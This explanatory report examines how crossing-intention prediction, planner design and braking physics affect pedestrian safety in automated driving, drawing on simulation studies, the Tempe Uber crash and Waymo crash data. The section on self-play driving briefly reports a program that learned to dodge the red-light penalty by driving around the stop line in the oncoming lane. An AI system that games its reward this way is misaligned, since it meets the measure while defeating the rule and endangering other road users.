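A crossing probability makes driving safer only if the planner responds to it well. The planner needs a probability threshold for braking, and the warning has to come early enough for braking to help.

### When to brake

Suppose the planner can either brake for the woman at the kerb or keep its speed, and a model gives the probability $p$ that she will cross if the car keeps its speed. Braking when she would have waited has a cost, $C_{\text{false}}$, which includes lost time, discomfort and the risk that the car behind runs into the ego-vehicle. Keeping speed when she steps out has a much higher cost, $C_{\text{miss}}$. The expected costs of the two choices are:

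$$\text{brake: } (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \qquad\qquad \text{keep speed: } p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

Braking has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If failing to brake for a pedestrian who crosses is 49 times as bad as braking for one who doesn't, the car should brake when the probability of crossing is above 1 / (1 + 49) = 0.02. For a pedestrian with a crossing probability of 0.10, the expected harm is 0.10 × 49 = 4.9 if the car keeps its speed and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 if it brakes, so it should brake. The usual threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

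The formula treats braking as a single decision, but a planner makes a new decision with every frame. While the woman is still far away, a miss does little harm because the planner can correct it a moment later. A miss becomes more serious as the car approaches the point where it can no longer stop in time. Easing off the accelerator is also less disruptive than braking hard, so a planner can reasonably do it at a lower probability.

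With a threshold this low, calibration matters most among small probabilities. If a model assigns a crossing probability of 0.01 to people who cross 5% of the time, the planner will not slow the car for any of them. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) provides some evidence that calibration affects planning. On a fixed set of recorded scenes, planning succeeded more often with predictors whose confidence levels were better calibrated. A lower displacement error did not necessarily help, and small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

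### When crossings are rare

Most pedestrians a car passes never step in front of it, whereas about 28% of PIE's test windows end in a crossing. Suppose a model catches 90% of crossers and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. The table shows its results for 1,000 pedestrians if 20 cross and if 280 cross.

| | 20 cross | 280 cross |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 18 | 252 |
| False warnings | 98 | 72 |
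| Missed crossers | 2 | 28 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 16% | 78% |

When crossings are rare, five out of six warnings are false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 false warnings alongside the same 18 correct ones.

Acting on the warnings can still be right, even though most of them are wrong. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, braking at every warning gives a total penalty of 98 × 1 + 2 × 49 = 196. Never braking gives 20 × 49 = 980, as does braking for everybody. Braking at the warnings therefore reduces the penalty by four fifths. Passengers might not accept 98 needless hard stops, which is another reason to respond to weak evidence by slowing gently.

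The model's probabilities also need correcting if the share of crossers on the road differs from the share in the data used to calibrate it. The correction multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the base-rate odds on the road to those in the calibration data. For a model calibrated on data with 28% crossers and used where 2% cross, this ratio is (0.02/0.98) / (0.28/0.72) = 0.052. An output of 0.5 (odds of 1) then becomes about 0.05. This assumes that crossers and non-crossers look the same in both places. Without the correction, a planner with a threshold of 0.02 would brake for nearly everyone.

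### Stopping times

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers during the reaction time $t_r$ plus the braking distance. At speed $v$ and with a constant deceleration $a$:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 40 km/h, a car braking hard on a dry road, at 6 metres per second squared, travels 10.3 metres before it stops. Research cited by Wang and colleagues found that human response times range from about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds covers 16.7 metres before braking and needs 27 metres in total, too far to stop for the woman 25 metres ahead. If an automated car needs 0.3 seconds to detect her, predict, plan and build up brake pressure, it can stop within 13.6 metres. The 0.3 seconds is an assumption, but prediction is a small part of it, since ADAPT takes 17 milliseconds.

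The next table shows the effect of each extra second of warning, counted back from the moment the car would reach the woman at its original speed. It assumes she is still in the car's path then.

| Warning | Human driver (1.5 s reaction) | Automated car (0.3 s reaction) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Hits her at 40 km/h | Hits her at 20 km/h |
| 2 s | Hits her at 27 km/h | Stops 9 m before her |
| 3 s | Stops 6 m before her | Stops 20 m before her |

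The human driver needs the third second of warning to stop in time to avoid a collision. The automated car can stop with two seconds of warning, and the third lets it brake more gently, at 2.1 instead of 3.3 metres per second squared.

Vinkestijn and You argue that a vehicle has to know two to four seconds ahead that a pedestrian will cross. They base this on their calculation that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. An automated car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs only 1.0 to 1.9 seconds of warning at those speeds, which is close to the range covered by the standard benchmark. Their argument is stronger on a slippery road, where an automated car that can brake at only 3 metres per second squared needs 3.5 seconds of warning at 70 km/h.

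Detecting a pedestrian early doesn't guarantee an early collision warning. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before.

### A driving system that uses estimated intentions

Wang and colleagues built a complete system in which a driving program acts on the estimated intentions of surrounding vehicles. They tested it in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on a town map with roundabouts, junctions and multi-lane roads. CARLA's autopilot drove the 100 other vehicles.

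The intention model uses spatial and temporal attention to predict whether a nearby vehicle will go left, go straight or go right. Wang and colleagues tried several lengths of past data and got the best results with four seconds. They also balanced the three classes. The model had an F1 of 92.3%, compared with 88.7% for the best of five baselines, SlowFast, a video network they adapted to the task. A bidirectional LSTM reached 85.6%. Most of the attention model's errors were false predictions of "right", which it made for 8% of the vehicles that went straight.

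The driving program receives these estimates together with the positions, speeds and accelerations of the ego-vehicle and its neighbours. It chooses between changing left, following the lane and changing right, and sets a heading and an acceleration. The program learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in the simulator and adjusting to the rewards. It earned 100 points for a safe arrival and lost 60 for a collision. It also lost points for sudden changes in acceleration, for being less than 3.5 seconds from a collision and for violating another vehicle's right of way by entering the area that vehicle would need in order to stop. A genetic algorithm searched for good starting values for the network parameters by repeatedly selecting, combining and randomly altering sets of them.

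Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The table compares the results with those of the best rival system, which learns first by imitating example drives and then by reinforcement learning. Time headway is the time the ego-vehicle would take to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead.

| System | Average speed (m/s) | Minimum time headway (s) | Right-of-way violations |
|---|---|---|---|
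| Full system | 15.4 | 1.133 | 1.8 |
| Without the awareness module | 14.9 | 1.002 | 2.2 |
| Without the genetic algorithm | 13.8 | 0.899 | 2.5 |
| Best rival | 15.1 | 0.799 | 5.6 |

Removing the awareness module shortened the minimum headway by 0.131 seconds, or about 2 metres at the full system's average speed. This is the most direct evidence in the study that estimating intentions helps the driving program. However, Wang and colleagues removed the module's spatial attention, temporal attention and intention inference all at once, so the effect of each is unknown.

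The module also accounts for only a small part of the system's lead over the rival. Without it, the system still kept 61% of its advantage in headway and 89% in right-of-way violations. The genetic algorithm contributed more on both measures. The reward for respecting right of way may also have helped, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether they trained the rival systems with the same reward.

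The intention scores come from simulated traffic, in which CARLA's autopilot follows traffic rules and changes lanes according to a program. The F1 of 92.3% shows how well the model predicts that program, and it may not carry over to human drivers, who hesitate, change their minds and break rules. Wang and colleagues report no pedestrians in the traffic, and their results tables include headways and violations but no collision rates.

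The researchers used a single random seed, so the differences between versions could partly be due to chance. They left out transformers, which usually need more data and computing power, but plan to include them in future work. They describe the model as using late fusion but don't compare it with other types of fusion. It is also unclear what the spatial attention works on, because the equations apply it to regions of an image, whereas the listed inputs are lane numbers, positions and speeds.

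### Prediction error and driving quality

An open-loop test compares predictions with recorded traffic, while in a closed-loop test the vehicle acts on its predictions and the traffic responds. If open-loop accuracy were a good guide to safe driving, vehicles using the predictors with the smallest open-loop errors should also drive most safely.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with eight predictors, from a rule that everyone keeps their current speed to a transformer called HiVT. They used each one to help drive a simulated car through crowds of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, in 50 scenarios per experiment. Of the two planners they used, one treated the predicted paths as certain, and the other, DESPOT, allowed for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. The driving score combined speed, smoothness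 and the share of time in which another road user was less than a metre away.

The average displacement error on recorded data did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to result in slightly better driving, but Tran and colleagues reject this trend as statistically unreliable. When they measured the errors while the car was driving, smaller errors correlated with better driving under both planners.

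Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to what they call the dynamics gap. A predictor affects how the car drives, and the car affects what other road users do, so either a model that predicts the woman will cross or one that predicts she will wait can turn out to be right. A recording contains only one outcome. By their calculation, this gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simple planner and 70.3% with DESPOT.

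These percentages are rough because they describe changes in a correlation across only eight predictors. In the second measurement, the errors and the driving scores also come from the same drives. A chaotic scene can make road users harder to predict and the car harder to drive, which would produce a correlation even if the prediction errors did not worsen the driving.

The time each prediction took also mattered. The last two columns below show DESPOT's driving score in real time and with the simulation slowed to give the planner 30 times as long.

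| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (transformer) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, DESPOT drove best with the constant-speed rule because the rule left it the most time to compare plans. Even with 30 times as long to compute, DESPOT drove no better with the transformer than with this rule. Faster hardware would reduce the disadvantage of slow models, but slowness does not explain the transformer's result with the extra time.

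Some errors also affect a decision more than others. Placing a parked car a metre too far back changes nothing, while placing the woman a metre too far from the road can change whether the car brakes. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) demonstrates this in simple simulated tasks without traffic. When noise affected the one variable that determined which goal was active, the agent failed in 43 of 240 attempts, mostly by walking into a hazard. The total prediction error did not reveal these failures.

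Similar mismatches appear when researchers score the ego-vehicle's own planned path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that plans from drives ending in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (median distance 1.2 metres) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) is more favourable to open-loop tests. It compared published scores for eight planners and found a rank correlation with closed-loop driving of 0.90 for a combined open-loop score, but only 0.45 for the open-loop collision score alone. A combined score can therefore rank planners fairly well even when its safety component is a poor guide.

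### Tests that change only the predictions

The clearest way to measure the value of prediction is to keep the planner fixed and change only its predictions. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Closing the Loop* with 50 recorded scenes in which the ego-vehicle and another road user would have reached the same place within three seconds of each other. The scenes included merges, junctions and pedestrian crossings.

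They used two planners. One considers only the most probable path of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares a separate plan for each of several possible paths and delays choosing between them. The predictors included Motion Transformer, a version of it with 86% fewer parameters, simple rules of motion, and an "oracle" that supplied the true future paths. The score runs from 0 to 1.

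| Predictor | Single-path planner: score | Collisions | Contingency planner: score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.75 | 6 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Motion Transformer | 0.70 | 6 | 0.82 | 4 |
| Smaller version | 0.70 | 8 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Simple rules of motion | 0.70 | 9 | 0.75 | 2 |

With perfect predictions, changing the planner reduced collisions from six to one. Changing the predictor had less effect, and with the contingency planner, the smaller Motion Transformer scored better than the original. The collision counts are too low to rank the predictors, since a single collision is 2% of the scenes.

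Better predictions helped the contingency planner somewhat. Every trained model scored higher than the simple rules, and the oracle scored highest. With the single-path planner, the two worst performers were versions of Autobot, whose predictions changed most from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that these changes forced the planner to keep revising its path. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such changes and driving quality, so the effect of these changes probably depends on the planner.

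Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, ran a similar experiment on 1,118 mostly routine scenes. They tested each planner with its usual predictions, perfect predictions or no predictions. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Usual predictions | Perfect predictions | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.84 | 93.80 | 41.07 |
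| GameFormer with DIPP | 79.83 | 81.04 | 58.14 |
| DIPP | 73.35 | 74.19 | 49.58 |
| DTPP | 64.54 | 53.65 | 51.09 |

PDM-Closed normally assumes that other road users keep their current speed. Giving it their actual future movements instead raised its score by about one point, while removing predictions altogether lowered it by more than 50. A planner needs some estimate of where others will be, but on routine roads a very simple one is nearly enough.

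DTPP, a planner that learned from human driving, did worse with perfect predictions than with its own. In one scene, it hit a pedestrian at a junction when given the true future but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast. This may be partly because the planner was trained with its own forecasts, so perfect predictions were unfamiliar input. Unfamiliar input also affects the results in the last column, because Distelzweig and colleagues removed predictions by replacing every future position with zero.

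They also used 80 harder scenes, with parked vehicles in the way, people crossing unexpectedly and lane changes in dense traffic. On these scenes, perfect predictions lowered DTPP's overall score from 37 to 25, even though they reduced its collisions. A combined score can therefore hide a gain in safety. The largest improvement came from letting PDM-Closed choose from more kinds of manoeuvre, including moves into other lanes, which raised its score from 42 to 64 without better predictions. Even perfect predictions cannot help a planner change lane if it never considers doing so.

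Two further studies changed how a model learns. *From Forecasting to Planning* (2025) compared a planner trained to predict future camera frames with one trained without this task. The planner that learned to predict frames avoided collisions better but made less progress along the route, so some of the safety gain may come from more cautious driving. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trained one model on recordings and another in simulation, where it had to deal with the results of its own predictions. The model trained in simulation had fewer collisions when the car updated its plan more often than every two seconds, as a real car would.

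None of these experiments tests crossing prediction directly. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of all other road users, who therefore could not respond to the ego-vehicle. Distelzweig and colleagues let simulated vehicles respond in some tests, but the pedestrians always followed their recorded movements. A constant-speed rule would also be no use for predicting whether the woman at the kerb will cross, because she is standing still.

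A suitable test would keep the planner fixed, swap one crossing model for another, and use simulated pedestrians who react to the car. Its results would depend on how realistic those pedestrians are. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), simulated pedestrians designed to behave like people crossed successfully in 82.3% of 10,000 runs and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. CARLA's standard pedestrians crossed successfully less often and collided more often under the same procedure. A car could therefore appear safer or more dangerous only because the researchers chose a different pedestrian model.

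### Planners without explicit intentions

A planner may not need a separate estimate of intention. In self-play, many copies of a driving program share a simulated road and learn from rewards, without human examples or intention labels. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, from Apple, describes a program trained this way on 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. The program had the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

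Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used the same approach with a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their program receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby objects, but not their intentions or whether they are vehicles or pedestrians. On three CARLA benchmarks, its transformer version had driving scores of 29, 17 and 23 out of 100, while Gigaflow's program had 93, 99 and 92.

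Most of this shortfall had little to do with predicting other road users. The program took wrong turns, got stuck and ignored stop signs when nobody was coming. It also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Its collision record was broadly similar to that of Gigaflow's program. Across the three benchmarks, it was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, who had appeared on the road close to the car. This supports the view that a car can avoid most collisions without explicitly estimating other road users' intentions, at least in simulation and when it knows exactly where everyone is.

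The main reply is that such a program still has to anticipate other road users, but does so internally. Sisask and colleagues gave their simulated drivers different rewards, so some avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. A program that shares the road with both types would benefit from learning to tell them apart by their movements.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for internal predictions of this kind. They studied a model that imitates human drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one that predicts the paths of several vehicles. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict the future positions of nearby vehicles from the network's internal numbers. The classifiers did better with these numbers than with the raw inputs, so the networks had learned something about where other vehicles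 would go.

In the first two models, however, the signal for the vehicle about to collide with the car became strong only in the last second. An automated car travelling at 40 km/h cannot stop in that time, even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Collisions were rare for the model trained by reinforcement learning, so there is less evidence about its timing.

Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal prediction for one vehicle and checked whether the car's own planned path, read from the network in the same way, changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the first model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third. In most of the 181 cases, they had inserted a false prediction that the other vehicle would get in the way. In only 34 did they correct a mistaken prediction, and the car did not drive the altered plans. The experiment therefore shows that internal predictions influence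 planning, but not that correcting them would prevent crashes.

Engineers can compare an explicit crossing probability with what pedestrians do, recalibrate it and choose a braking threshold. An internal prediction is harder to use this way because engineers first have to find it in the model, and a classifier may recover it only roughly. Jeon and colleagues' classifier, for example, divides the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide, which are too coarse to distinguish the kerb from the road.

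Another problem with self-play is that the program learns to expect drivers like itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that such programs can develop driving conventions that are effective but incompatible with those of people. Two copies might both learn to pass through a narrow gap at speed, while a human driver would expect one of them to give way. Cornelisse and colleagues address this by adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training. This is far less data than imitation methods need, but the program still learns how people behave from human examples.

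## What crashes and road records show

Investigators can sometimes trace a collision to a wrong prediction if they have the vehicle's internal data. The best example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Records of later collisions are much less detailed. Fleet crash rates cover far more driving, but they measure the vehicle's overall performance rather than its predictions.

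### How the prediction failed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane of a wide avenue. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place without a crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board used Uber's data to reconstruct the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, shows what the software predicted at each moment.

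Uber's software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then generated possible paths from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. The software gave objects classed as "other" no goal and assumed they would stay where they were.

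Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The NTSB's timeline shows the effect:

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
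| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Most times the software reclassified the walking woman, it treated her as a stationary object, because a single position gives no speed or direction. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed she had the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would move along the road with the traffic. In both cases, it did not predict that she would enter the SUV's path.

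At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

Her actual movement was simple. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 7 metres in roughly four seconds before reaching the SUV's lane. She moved nearly a metre sideways every half-second, which a vehicle following its lane would not do. Had the software kept her earlier positions, it could have predicted the collision by assuming she would keep the same speed and direction.

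Classifying the woman as a pedestrian might not have been enough for Uber's software to predict that she would cross. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing away from crosswalks.

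Uber's system lost the time it needed to stop because its predictions were wrong. The system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and increased it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 72 km/h, it therefore needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough time to stop.

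### The braking rules and the operator

Uber's braking rules made the effects of the late recognition worse. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it was worried about false alarms causing violent, needless manoeuvres. After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

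Local police estimated that the SUV could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked that hard 0.3 seconds after recognising the emergency, it would have reached the woman at about 30 km/h instead of 63. The planning rules caused the harm from this extra speed, regardless of how good the prediction was.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 versions, because she would have had time to walk clear of the slower car. In the other three, the impact speed was below 16 km/h. Volvo's production system, which responds to a collision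 path, might therefore have saved her without estimating her intention.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before it. She looked down before the software had detected anything, so its wrong predictions did not cause her inattention. Uber had also reduced its test crews from two people to one, and the NTSB found that the company rarely checked whether operators were following its rules.

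After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history when an object's class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. Uber said the new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber made this assessment already knowing the details of the crash, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

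### Later collisions with pedestrians

In San Francisco in 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injuries, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Knowing a pedestrian's intention doesn't help predict where a car's impact will throw them. The dragging came after the impact, so it must have resulted from a failure to detect where the person was or to plan what to do after a collision, but the study's account is too brief to tell which.

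The collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 raises a different problem, because the pedestrian was hidden. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the opening file of an investigation by the US road safety regulator, a Waymo vehicle with nobody at the wheel hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The collision happened at drop-off time within two blocks of an elementary school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

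Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as the child emerged from behind the SUV, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). If so, it could not have done so sooner. A crossing model that needs half a second of video of the pedestrian would have had no footage of the child before that moment. But the school, the other children and the double-parked cars were all signs that somebody might run out, and a planner could have slowed the car in response.

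The Waymo robotaxi that hit a child in Santa Monica might have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. Waymo gave its speed as 17 mph (27 km/h), according to Hawkins, in *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa*. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) puts the impact speed below 6 mph (10 km/h). If the car reacted in 0.3 seconds and then braked at 6 metres per second squared, it travelled about 6.5 metres between the child's appearance and an impact at 10 km/h. It would have stopped in 5.8 metres from 24 km/h. The reaction time and braking rate are assumptions, but the conclusion also holds if the car braked harder or reacted more slowly.

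NHTSA is therefore asking whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution near the school and how it behaved after the impact. These are mostly questions about planning. The agency's opening file contains neither answers nor the vehicle's predictions from before the child appeared. Teoh and colleagues mention an NTSB investigation of a Waymo vehicle that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, apparently the same collision. An NTSB report as detailed as the one on Tempe could show whether the software had allowed for a hidden child.

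An earlier NHTSA investigation concerns a risk to children but no collision. The agency opened it in October 2025 after a Waymo vehicle failed to stop for a school bus in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News. Waymo vehicles also kept passing school buses illegally in Austin despite several attempts to fix the problem. A car must stop for a school bus with its stop signals on whether or not a child is in view, so the fault is probably in recognising the signals or following the rule, and better predictions about individual pedestrians would not fix it.

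### What the federal crash files contain

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues read the reports on 736 crashes up to December 2024, including some in which the automated vehicle had a human supervisor on board. Of these crashes, 83 involved contact with a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or someone on a small vehicle such as a scooter. Most of the 83 were very minor, and the researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported 20 to the police.

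The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 3 of these 20 crashes. A prediction error could still have contributed to the other 17, since a car that misjudges a cyclist and stops in the way may be the one that gets hit. The reports seldom allow a closer look, because nearly all the written descriptions were at least partly blacked out, some of them completely. Near misses are even harder to study, because when a pedestrian jumps back in time there is usually no crash to report.

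### Crash rates by type of road user

The latest fleet figures, from Waymo, cover 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km) up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues independently compared crashes serious enough to report to the police, with or without injuries, using about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The expected numbers in the fourth column come from their human crash rates.

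| Road user hit | Waymo's analysis: actual / expected | Reduction | Teoh and colleagues: actual / expected | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 / 93 | 93% | 1 / 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 9 / 65 | 86% | 3 / 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 8 / 43 | 82% | 1 / 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles had a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers' rate across all types of crash, which is strong evidence that the vehicles crash less often. The numbers for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are too small to show a difference. All three intervals for the ratio of the two rates include 1, which would mean equal rates.

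Waymo's much larger reductions depend partly on the human crash rate it uses for comparison. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian crashes over the same distance, or 0.34 per million miles. That is about four times the human rate of 0.08 that Teoh and colleagues calculated, and Waymo's human rate for cyclist crashes is nearly five times theirs. Waymo raises the human figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use averages for whole urban regions.

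In a stricter comparison, using the lower human rates, human drivers would have about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 7 pedestrian crashes, which is 69% fewer and too large a difference for chance to explain. It had 9 cyclist and 8 motorcyclist crashes, which are 34% and 42% fewer, but chance could explain either difference. This comparison is probably too strict, because a car in a busy city centre meets more people on foot than one in a suburb. The evidence of a lower crash rate is therefore good for pedestrians but less certain for cyclists and motorcyclists.

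The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Waymo cannot match the human figures to its own driving by time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo vehicles in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so there were fewer people inside to be hurt. This affects comparisons of injuries in general but matters less for pedestrians.

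These results also apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies, which publish little or no mileage.

The same data give some indication of whether false alarms cause rear-end crashes. In Uber's earlier testing, other vehicles rear-ended its cars in 25 of 37 crashes and incidents. If Waymo's cars often braked for pedestrians who were not going to cross, they might be rear-ended more often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 40% lower, although the uncertainty range for the ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no difference. These data show no sign that needless braking causes extra rear-end crashes.

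### Automatic emergency braking

Vinkestijn and You cite research on real crashes, in which automatic emergency braking was associated with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no reduction on roads with speed limits above 50 mph (80 km/h). These systems help a human driver by reacting to an imminent collision, so the 27% figure roughly indicates what late braking can achieve without predicting a crossing seconds ahead. It may also reflect differences between drivers of cars with and without the system.

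The limit at high speeds fits the physics of late braking. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, starting 1.4 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian, can stop in time from speeds up to 60 km/h. From 80 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. Earlier prediction could therefore help most on fast roads, but PIE's recordings come from downtown Toronto, so they are a poor test of earlier prediction on those roads.

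The 27% figure for emergency braking and Waymo's 93% are not comparable, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of predicting intentions. Emergency braking leaves a human in charge until the last moment, while Waymo replaces the driver. The two figures also come from different roads and use different human baselines.

### Isolating the effect of prediction

The number of crashes a driverless car avoids is not enough to work out how much better prediction helped, because the car also differs from a human-driven one in other ways. It has sensors facing in every direction, it does not get drunk or look at a phone, and its developers choose how fast it drives. Suppose Waymo avoided 86 pedestrian crashes. Constant attention might account for 60 of them, lower speeds for 20 and better prediction for 6, or the split might be 20, 20 and 46.

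A company could measure the effect of prediction by giving half its fleet a new crossing model and keeping everything else the same. But pedestrian injury crashes are too rare to use as the measure. At Waymo's current rate of these crashes, even if the new model halved them, the fleet would need about 3.5 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is 13 times the distance in Waymo's analysis. Hard braking and close passes are more common, so counting them would take far fewer miles, but the company would also have to show that they predict injuries well.

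Companies publish some of their prediction research. Waymo's *Wayformer* paper, for example, describes the model's design, training data and prediction errors in metres. The paper does not establish which model Waymo's taxis use, how well that model predicts crossings on the road or how the planner uses its output. Waymo's safety figures are counts of crashes, injuries and airbag deployments, which are outcomes of the whole system.

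The most detailed public description of prediction software in a vehicle that hit a pedestrian still comes from the investigation of a crash involving Uber's software. A comparable disclosure for the Santa Monica crash would include the paths the software calculated as possible before the child appeared, the speed it planned, and whether it accounted for the possibility of a child behind the parked SUV.
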